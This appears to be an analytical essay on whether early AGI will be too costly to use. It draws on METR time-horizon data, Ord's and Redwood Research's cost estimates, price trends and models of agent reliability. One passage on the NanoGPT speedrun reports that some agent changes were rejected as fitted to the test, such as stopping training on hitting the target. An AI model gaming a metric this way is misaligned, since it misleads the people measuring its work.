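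Rising investment has also weakened one of their arguments. In another forum comment, Sanders reasoned that a 10% chance of capturing 10% of the value from doubling the world economy for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion. AI companies' spending, hiring and valuations were far below that, which suggested to Sanders that well-informed insiders thought transformative AGI was far off. Four technology companies have since planned about $650 billion of capital spending for 2026 alone. That is still well short of $10 trillion, and some of it pays for ordinary cloud computing, but by Sanders's reasoning it is evidence that transformative AGI will arrive sooner.

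Sanders regretted not spending some pages of the paper on how quickly AGI's computing needs would fall over time. The 390-fold drop in cost per puzzle between two OpenAI systems suggests that this was a serious omission, because it exceeds the total improvement the paper expected from hardware over twenty years. But the drop was measured on only one kind of puzzle, and neither system is AGI.

The slow-learning assumption is harder to judge. Sanders proposed testing it by looking at self-driving taxis in 2030. Taxis that could quickly learn to drive in new areas with unfamiliar signs and rules would be strong evidence for faster progress, while taxis that still struggled in crowded parking lots would be evidence against it.

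The prediction that early AGIs would be "expensive and uneven" has held up better as a description of the systems leading towards AGI. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and lists the nature of the gap between tidy and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Costs also vary by task. In 2023, a forum commenter observed that GPT-4 already wrote text for much less than a person at $25 an hour would charge for similar work. On abstract puzzles, however, GPT-5.2 Pro later cost many times more than a person.

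## Do AI agents cost less than people for the same work?

An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, without a person directing each step. When an agent can complete a self-contained software task, it usually costs far less than a person would, about 3% as much according to a March 2026 estimate. Agents have less of a cost advantage in open-ended research. In a July 2026 test, the best agents were better value than people only up to a budget of roughly $3,000.

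METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, collected the data behind both figures. Its best-known measure does not include cost, and researchers disagree about whether agents are getting more expensive compared with people.

### The time horizon

That measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The length is the time a skilled person needs, however long the agent takes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, from choices that take a person a second to software projects that take 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and ran each AI model about eight times on each one. For each model they then fitted a curve:

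chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so the model has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon.

OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and its 2025 model o3 had one of 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. A forum post about the update, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. By May 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the test, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above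 16 hours are unreliable.

METR deliberately leaves cost out because it wants to measure the most a model can do, so it lets the agent keep spending until more spending no longer helps. For some work that point is hard to find, and a statement about what a system can do means little without a budget. In a July 2026 review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) quotes results for AlphaCode, an earlier programming system, which solved almost none of its problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries, and over 30% with a million. METR also describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute limited how much text agents could process, because without the limit they succeeded too often to calculate a horizon.

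### Ord's hourly costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked how much agents cost per hour of human work they replace. If agents' time horizons (the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long people take) and their costs both triple every year, agents stay equally competitive with people. If costs grow faster, Ord wrote, the trend in time horizons becomes like Formula 1, "showing what is possible, but not what is practical".

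Ord asked METR how much it had spent on each model. METR explained that it sometimes spends just enough to reach a model's best performance and sometimes many times more, so its total spending is a poor measure of what that performance costs. Ord instead used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows each model's time horizon at different levels of spending. The line for people is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' time horizons rise quickly at first and then flatten as spending increases.

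Dividing the spending by the horizon gives an hourly cost at each point on a model's curve. Ord called the point with the lowest hourly cost the "sweet spot". Beyond it, spending must rise by a larger percentage than the horizon does. He also marked a "saturation point", where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%, and acknowledged that this cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

| Who does the work | Point on the curve | Cost per hour of human work |
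|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | best rate | $120 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon | $350 |

On these figures, GPT-5 needed about $10 to reach a horizon of 45 minutes and $240 to reach two hours. Its cost rose about 25-fold for a less than threefold increase in horizon, and it still failed half the time at the longer horizon.

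Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending explained part of METR's trend. If so, practical use would fall further and further behind what the best systems could do. This supports premise 1 of the showcase argument, that the first AGI would cost a great deal to run, but Ord expected a delay, with users having to wait for costs to come down.

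Ord acknowledged several weaknesses in this analysis. The chart covered few models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend. Some curves looked flat and then jumped at the end because the models gave their answers only at the last moment, so they had probably been making progress before the jump. Most seriously, METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 from those of an older model, o1, and Ord suspected that the true figures were several times lower. Those two models account for much of the upward trend. Epoch AI adds that every model in the comparison was state of the art when it came out, so the analysis can't show how cheap the same ability became later.

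### Bigger tasks cost more

An agent's bill can rise because it takes on bigger tasks, for which a person would also charge more, or because it spends more relative to a person on the same task. Ryan Greenblatt drew this distinction in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026). Only the second makes agents less competitive. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models completing bigger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost. AI systems' gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad were probably an exception that depended on using much more computing relative to human cost. The post's graphs use invented data, so it offers an untested hypothesis.

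In a forum discussion of *Distinguish between inference scaling*, Greenblatt also told Ord that METR's cost curves show how well an agent does when someone cuts it off early, rather than the best performance available for a given budget. An agent that knew it had only $5 to spend might use the money differently.

Redwood Research published a more direct reply to Ord in March 2026, using METR's public data on individual attempts. For each model, Redwood took the successful attempts at tasks close to the model's 50% time horizon and divided the inference cost of each attempt by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. The median cost ratio for the latest models was about 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

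The reply also considers a firm that will pay no more than a set share of the human cost. For each task length, it multiplies the chance that a model completes the task by the chance that a successful attempt stays within the limit. The model's affordable time horizon is the longest task for which the result is at least 50%. With a limit of 1/32 of the human cost, or $3.75 for work that would cost $120 from a person, this horizon still doubled about every three months, nearly the same rate as with no limit. If heavy spending had driven the progress, a limit this tight should have slowed it considerably.

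### Why the estimates differ

In its reply, Redwood Research mainly objects to how Ord calculated hourly cost. The spending figure on METR's chart is a limit that applies to every task, and an agent fails a task if it doesn't finish within that limit. The time horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks together, so successes on long tasks raise the horizon even when it is still much shorter than those tasks. Ord therefore divides a budget large enough for the long tasks by the shorter time horizon.

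Suppose a firm lets an agent spend up to $40 on each task. The agent completes tasks that take a person 90 minutes for $2 each and a few six-hour tasks for $40 each, and its fitted horizon is two hours. Dividing the $40 limit by the two-hour horizon gives $20 per hour of human work, but the agent costs less than that on every task it completes. The 90-minute tasks cost $1.33 per hour of human work and the six-hour tasks cost $6.67.

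In the reply's main example, GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, a person would cost $120 to $240 for such tasks, so GPT-5 cost about 1% as much or less. Yet the spending limit had to exceed $10 before GPT-5's time horizon reached that range. Above $10, most of the increase in the horizon came from successes on tasks of four to 16 hours. In effect, the calculation divides the cost of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. Across the models in the reply, it overstated the median hourly cost of successful work by a factor of nine to 64. Because the error varies so much between models, it could also produce a misleading trend.

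This objection is convincing. An agent that has a $10 limit and finishes for $1.29 costs $1.29. The limit does matter for failures, since an agent that never finds the answer may spend all of it, but firms can lower the limit if most successes are cheap. Ord's argument still holds in one respect, which is that each model eventually reaches a point where further spending achieves little. METR's review cites a 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues, which found that newer models improve mainly by completing more tasks and doing so more reliably, and less by using fewer resources. That fits Greenblatt's hypothesis better than the idea that developers are achieving longer time horizons simply by spending more.

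### How reliable the 3% figure is

The 3% figure is based only on successful attempts, and agents may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them. The cost ratio falls as tasks get longer, which is some sign of this. When Redwood Research included failed attempts, the costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3 rose because their failed attempts were also expensive. Most other models' costs hardly changed. But the cost of a failed attempt doesn't show what a success would have cost, so this check only partly deals with the problem.

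If each attempt costs 3% of what a person would cost and half the attempts fail, the expected cost of a success is 6% of the human cost. Under the break-even condition, if a person would charge $100 for a task, a $3 attempt with a 50% chance of success is worth making as long as checking it costs less than $47. For software tasks like METR's, then, running the model costs little compared with paying a person, and checking the work could easily cost more than running the model.

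Retrying also helps less than was assumed in calculating the 6% figure. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest. A firm would still need people for about a third of the work, however often it retried.

Prices are another source of error. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and usually charge more for tokens that a model writes than for tokens it reads. METR's data gives only the total number of tokens for each attempt, so the reply assumes that half were read and half were written. It uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, which listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's own price. An error of two or three times would matter if agents cost nearly as much as people, but it makes little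 difference when they cost 3% as much. These are the prices customers pay, which may or may not cover the developers' own costs.

I find the human side of the ratio more worrying.

The people METR timed were unfamiliar with each project, as a new hire would be. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If a firm could give the task to a maintainer at the same hourly pay, an agent that costs 3% as much as the contractor would cost 15% to 54% as much as the maintainer. If half the agent's attempts failed, that would rise to 30% to 108%, and at the top of that range the agent saves nothing. This calculation is rough because it applies a ratio from a few tasks to all of them, but it suggests that agents save much less where an experienced employee is available than where a firm would have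 to bring in an outsider.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, in that they are self-contained and a computer can score the results. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, and METR reports that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The cost ratio can differ greatly even between tidy tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro's ratio on the abstract puzzles mentioned earlier was roughly 20 to 40, at least 600 times the 3% figure.

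Running costs therefore did not hold agents back on well-specified software tasks in early 2026. This is evidence against premise 1, but only for the kinds of work agents could already do. Redwood Research acknowledges in its reply that the first AI with human-level intelligence may cost more than human labour, but expects cheap versions to follow soon afterwards.

### Open-ended research

A firm can stop paying for a well-specified task once the agent completes it. Research usually has no such end point, so the comparison depends on how much further progress the next dollar buys. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure for this called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value at smaller budgets and the person at larger ones. The agent's costs include computing for experiments as well as running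 the model.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR interviewed two leading contributors to estimate what progress costs when people do the work. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates to match the interviews. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. The true cost is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out academic research that inspired some records and time spent thinking between records. One contributor put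 that thinking time, including conversations with others, at about 500 hours over a year.

METR then gave six AI models the record from March 2026, which took about 86 seconds, and asked them to beat it. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had expenditure horizons of between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. At METR's rate for human work, $10,000 would have bought a speedup of about 4%.

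The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's would be acceptable, which leaves roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. Some of the rejected changes were too closely fitted to the test, such as stopping training as soon as the model hit the target. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

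The expenditure horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress, as METR's own figures show:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the assumption tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. METR suspects that it has underestimated the human effort. If so, the headline figures understate the agents' value for money. The speedup of 1% to 1.5% is more certain than any of the dollar amounts.

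### Why research favours people at larger budgets

Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even if the agent can beat a person on a budget of $1,000. METR explains why with a model based on picking apples. An agent picks the fruit within its reach quickly and cheaply, but then finds little more, however much anyone spends, while people pick more slowly but can reach higher. GPT-5.5, for example, produced about 650 versions of its solution, most of which rearranged the same few settings.

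The starting point made this worse for the agents, because contestants had already spent two years improving the program, and an AI had set at least one of the earlier records. METR estimates that people took about two hours per 1% improvement when adapting the program to use a known technique, and about eight times as long for an original idea. Agents are probably at their best with known techniques, but the program already used most of those by March 2026. METR's time-horizon tasks are easier in this respect, because a person has already completed most of them in a known time.

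Experiments were also expensive, making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Most of the bill would have remained even if the AI models had been free. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. METR thinks its agents wasted money because they had constant access to many chips. But it doubts that a more economical setup would have produced a much larger speedup, because the agents' progress flattened early.

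Checking research can also be expensive. Each training run in the contest took less than two minutes, but the timings varied so much that METR repeated the run at least 40 times for every claimed improvement. For the largest AI models, developers may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before they know whether a new training method works, and a cheaper agent would do little to reduce that cost.

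Agents can save money on research even if they don't beat people at every budget. METR points out that a sensible laboratory would use an agent until the next dollar bought more progress from a person, and then switch. This would save less than the expenditure horizon, so less than $3,300 for the NanoGPT contest. METR estimates that all the human work on the contest is worth about $250,000.

These results cover one contest and agents working alone. People usually work with AI, and METR expects a person who uses an agent well to outperform both a person alone and an agent alone, though it cites a 2025 study as evidence that people can do worse with AI than without it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which are newer than the models it tested. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 matches its predecessor's performance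 with 26% fewer steps on average and wastes less effort on dead ends, which should help with this kind of work. If agents eventually beat people at every budget, there will be no crossing point to measure.

Better models may also widen the gap between kinds of work. In April 2026, Redwood Research forecast that by the end of the year, agents would have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas. The forecast horizon at 90% reliability was only hours or days.

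## How fast does the price of a given level of AI ability fall?

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of AI ability falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, an AGI that first cost a thousand times as much as a person would match a person's cost in under three years. Other measures show much slower falls, and it is unclear which rate would apply to AGI.

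### Fixed ability, best ability and the total bill

People who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper are often talking about different quantities. The price of a fixed ability, such as answering three-quarters of a set of science questions correctly, can fall while the price of the best ability available rises. A user's total bill can rise too.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running AI models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest market price at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of matching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. But the cost of running the record-holding model rose three- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models are bigger and reason at greater length. For example, if computing becomes ten times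 cheaper but the next small improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

A user's bill is the price per token, times the tokens per task, times the number of tasks. The research firm Gartner (2026) estimates that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. If the price per token falls tenfold, but a firm switches to an agent that uses 20 times as many tokens per task and gives it five times as many tasks, the firm's bill rises tenfold. Buyers also put their savings into better models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that list prices for a given ability and speed fall 71% a year, while the average price buyers pay per token falls only 17%.

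The rising cost of record-setting models supports premise 1 of the showcase argument, that the first AGI would be expensive to run. But how long it would stay expensive depends on how fast the price of a given level of ability falls. A firm's rising AI bill is poor evidence about that price, since the firm may be paying more because it is getting more work done.

### What the measurements show

In 2025 Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that matched the scores of earlier, well-known models on six tests. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. The figures also exclude the extra tokens that reasoning models use. In February 2026 Epoch AI put the trend at very roughly five- to tenfold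 a year.

Roodman and Bye's 13-fold figure comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 update, which measures the cost of reaching a given score, including any extra tokens used. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less.

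The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors match it.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall. The price per token at constant ability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and didn't fall at all in the last six months of that period. Zhu's index covers the whole market, whereas Epoch AI follows the cheapest model at each score. Most of the improvement comes from new models, so customers who stay with an old model see little of it. Zhu also finds no clear fall in the price per completed task, but the data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, too few to test the 13-fold figure. *Tiered Super-Moore's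 Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, which is close to Zhu's rate.

| What is measured | Source | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost of reaching a given score | Roodman and Bye | 13-fold |
| Cost of matching a given score, 2024–2025 | Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold |
| List price at constant ability and speed, weighted by use | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 3.4-fold |
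| List price per token at constant ability | Zhu | 1.7-fold |
| Average price paid per token, whatever the ability | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 1.2-fold |

For AGI, the cheapest-model measures are the most relevant, because a firm that wanted human-level work would look for the cheapest system that could do it. But a model that matches an older one on a test may not match it at work. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on tests and seem more brittle elsewhere. The price of real work is therefore probably falling more slowly than 13-fold. Tests that resemble jobs would give the best evidence, but their results so far are limited. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 4.7-fold yearly fall from just 13 data points, with a margin of error wide enough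 to include no fall at all.

### Why prices fall

Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes of the price decline by looking at open-weight models. Anyone can download and host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year across all models and 4.6-fold among open-weight ones, which implies a factor of about 1.2 from market competition. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.4 and better algorithms for the remaining 3.2. On competition mathematics, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.5 for market competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 3.2 figure but notes that it is based on a few open-weight models over a short period.

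"Better algorithms" covers several techniques. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, which costs more per token to run. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of their network for each token. Serving has also become more efficient. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model generate them one by one.

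Developers have also trained models to reason more briefly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by that December GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. The cost fell less than the token count because GPT-5.2 costs more per token. Epoch AI calculates that it fell to about a third.

The price would fall much more slowly if models didn't get smaller. Gartner forecasts that running a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. A 90% fall over five years is only about 1.6-fold a year. Epoch AI thinks models probably can't shrink below a certain size and still be capable general agents, however well developers distil them. If AGI needed a model near that size from the start, most of the fall in price would have to come from better chips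 and more efficient serving.

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated an unreleased version of o3 on ARC-AGI, the set of abstract puzzles mentioned earlier. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the system scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 budget and 87.5% in a more expensive mode that used about 172 times as much computing power.

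Estimates of that mode's cost vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues give about $3,000 a puzzle. Data Phoenix later reported an estimate of $200 a puzzle for the cheaper mode, which would put the expensive mode at about $34,400.

For some months this was the kind of showcase the argument describes. The Decoder reported that the version of o3 OpenAI put on sale in April 2025 scored only 41% to 53% on the same test. But in December 2025, a year after the demonstration, GPT-5.2 Pro did about as well as the expensive preview for $11.64 a puzzle. The 390-fold fall cited earlier assumes the preview cost about $4,500 a puzzle. With the other two estimates, the fall is about 260-fold or 3,000-fold.

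All of these rates are far above Epoch AI's average, probably because the preview used computing so inefficiently. Raising its score from 75.7% to 87.5% took 172 times as much computing, and later models didn't need that brute-force approach. If a developer first reaches AGI by similar brute force, its price could also fall steeply within a year or so.

If the price fell 13-fold a year from $11.64 a puzzle, the preview's score would cost about 90 cents a puzzle by December 2026. If it fell fivefold a year, the score would cost about $2.30. The lower extrapolation is close to the 30 to 60 cents that a person is supposed to cost, but the human figure is uncertain too. For ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, Data Phoenix reports a human cost of $17 a puzzle, based on what the organisers paid a panel to attend and solve the puzzles.

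### How long AGI would take to match a person's cost

Suppose AGI first costs M times as much as a person for the same work, and its price falls by a factor of k each year. After t years it costs M/k^t times as much as a person. This equals one when

t = ln M / ln k

The table gives the wait in years. The columns for 13 and 1.7 use Epoch AI's and Zhu's rates.

| First cost, compared with a person | k = 13 | k = 10 | k = 3 | k = 1.7 |
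|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 | 3 | 6.3 | 13.5 |
| 100,000 times | 4.5 | 5 | 10.5 | 22.6 |

The gap in the bottom row matches the most expensive case in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast. They thought that gap was unlikely to close by 2043, but at k = 3 it closes in about a decade.

The wait depends more on the factor by which the price falls each year (k) than on the size of the initial cost gap (M). If AGI were initially ten times more expensive, the wait would be one year longer at k = 10 and about two years longer at k = 3. If AI prices fell as slowly as the cost of rocket launches, which halved only once in four decades, closing a thousandfold gap would take about 400 years.

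The formula assumes that k stays constant, but Epoch AI finds that it shrinks. If the yearly fall in price slowed smoothly from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years and then stayed there, a thousandfold gap would still close in about 2.7 years, because the fast early fall would offset the slower later one. A 100,000-fold gap would take 5.6 years instead of 4.5.

A larger problem is that k comes from tests that models had already passed. Many of the techniques that made those scores cheaper might not work as well for AGI. Distillation, for example, could lose the breadth that makes a system general. Zhu also finds signs that some test questions leaked into training data, which would make cheap models look better than they are. Leaving out the suspect tests barely changes the models' ranking, but it makes the estimated fall in price considerably slower under two of Zhu's three methods.

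The formula also leaves out the cost of retries and checking. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly when these costs are included.

### Prices below cost

Another commenter objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are subsidizing part of the fall in price. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* does record that two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, launched at promotional prices that their developers later raised.

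A constant discount would not affect k, because it lowers the price by the same proportion every year. Subsidies exaggerate the trend only if the discount grows. Suppose developers charged their full costs in 2023 and only a tenth of them three years later. If prices fell 13-fold a year over that period, costs fell only about sixfold a year, and a thousandfold gap would take 3.8 years to close instead of 2.7. Allowing for subsidies could therefore add about a year to the delay, but even large subsidies are unlikely to account for most of the trend. The 4.6-fold yearly fall in prices for open-weight models supports this, since a company that only hosts somebody else's model has less reason to sell at a loss.

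### Chips and electricity

Renting the same chip has become more expensive in 2026. In November, Nvidia told investors that customers renewing long rentals of its older Hopper chips were paying twice the original price, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (*英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压*, 2026). Rents for its newer B300 had risen more than 60% since launch. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October.

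Exact GPU rents are hard to determine. In mid-October, customers actually paid $2.74 an hour to rent Nvidia's H100, while the typical advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rents also sometimes fall. The rent for a B300 dropped 5.7% in the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

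Chip rents can rise while AI gets cheaper to run. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the same November call that the cost per token had fallen nearly 60% since May, and that the resulting demand had filled cloud companies' data centres. If a chip rents for 60% more but produces three times as many tokens an hour, each token costs about half as much.

A single doubling of rents would delay parity by about four months at k = 10, or eight months at k = 3. The price of a fixed ability would stop falling only if rents rose as fast as efficiency improved every year.

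Electricity is a small part of the price of renting an AI chip. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, so even at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour it uses about 14 cents of electricity an hour, roughly 5% of its rental price. A power shortage would matter mainly because it would limit how many chips data centres can run.

The number of chips may limit AGI's use more than the cost of running them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, but that demand for chips still exceeds supply. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives nearly two billion as an upper estimate of how many AI agents could soon run on cheap models. If an AGI needed a thousand times as much computing power as those models, the same chips could run about two million copies.

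Owners of scarce chips would sell to the highest bidders, so AGI's price could stay above a person's wage even after its running cost had fallen below that wage. Wide use would have to wait for more chips and power stations. Unlike in the showcase argument, every available copy would be in use, and the high price would give chipmakers and cloud companies a reason to expand.

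## How much do errors and checking add to the cost?

When an AI agent gets a task wrong, somebody has to find the error and pay for another attempt. Running an agent on the software tasks discussed earlier cost about 3% as much as paying a person. But if the agent usually fails, and checking each attempt takes a person a fifth as long as doing the task, the total can come close to what a person would cost.

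### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It assumes that the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Success then declines with length the way a radioactive substance decays, and the agent has a half-life, H, which equals its 50% time horizon. The chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

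p = 0.5^(t/H)

If attempts are independent, the expected number of attempts for one success is 1/p, or 2^(t/H).

An agent with a four-hour half-life completes half of four-hour tasks, a quarter of eight-hour tasks and one in 16 of 16-hour tasks. Ord's explanation is that a long task is a series of smaller ones that all have to go right, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. This would explain why an agent with an even chance of completing a one-day task has only a one-in-four chance of completing a two-day task.

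Agents are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. In the model, an agent with a 16-hour half-life succeeds 90% of the time on tasks of about two and a half hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of 14 minutes. Ord calculated that if half-lives double every seven months, agents reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after they reach 50%. If half-lives grow tenfold a year, the more recent pace, the wait would be a little under two years.

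### An eight-hour task

Suppose a firm gives an eight-hour task to an agent with a four-hour half-life. Each attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge for the task, and checking it costs another 20%. The agent needs four attempts on average, so the total is 4 × 23%, or 92% of the person's price. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Expected attempts | Running | Checking | Total, as share of human cost |
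|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 12% | 80% | 92% |
| Free computing | 4 | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Checking costs half as much | 4 | 12% | 40% | 52% |
| Half-life of 16 hours | 1.4 | 4.2% | 28.3% | 32.5% |

Making computing free saves less than either of the other changes, and it only slightly raises the maximum length of task worth giving to the agent. In the starting case, the agent is cheaper than a person on tasks of up to about 8.5 hours. Free computing raises that limit to 9.3 hours, while doubling the half-life raises it to 17 hours.

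The price of running the agent matters less here only because it is already low. If the first AGI cost ten times as much to run as a person costs to employ, computing would be most of the bill. But once running it costs a few percent of what a person costs, further price cuts save almost nothing, and the firm's costs depend on how often the system fails and how hard its failures are to find.

### How well the model fits

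Ord fitted the half-life curve to METR's results for six agents. It matched them about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Under the half-life model, an agent's time horizon at 80% reliability should be about a third of its horizon at 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter, and Kwa and colleagues found ratios between a quarter and a sixth. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than the model predicts.

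In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant half-life. He had been persuaded by Gus Hamilton's analysis of the same data, which allows the failure rate to change during a task:

p = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

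With k at 0.6, the agent in the example completes 35% of eight-hour tasks instead of 25%, and the total cost falls from 92% to 66% of the human cost. Free computing would lower it to 57%, while a 16-hour horizon would lower it to 36%, so reliability still matters more than price. But very high reliability is harder to reach. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute, instead of 14 minutes. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, yet it gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain". That is a serious gap in the evidence because a lot of useful work requires 99% reliability.

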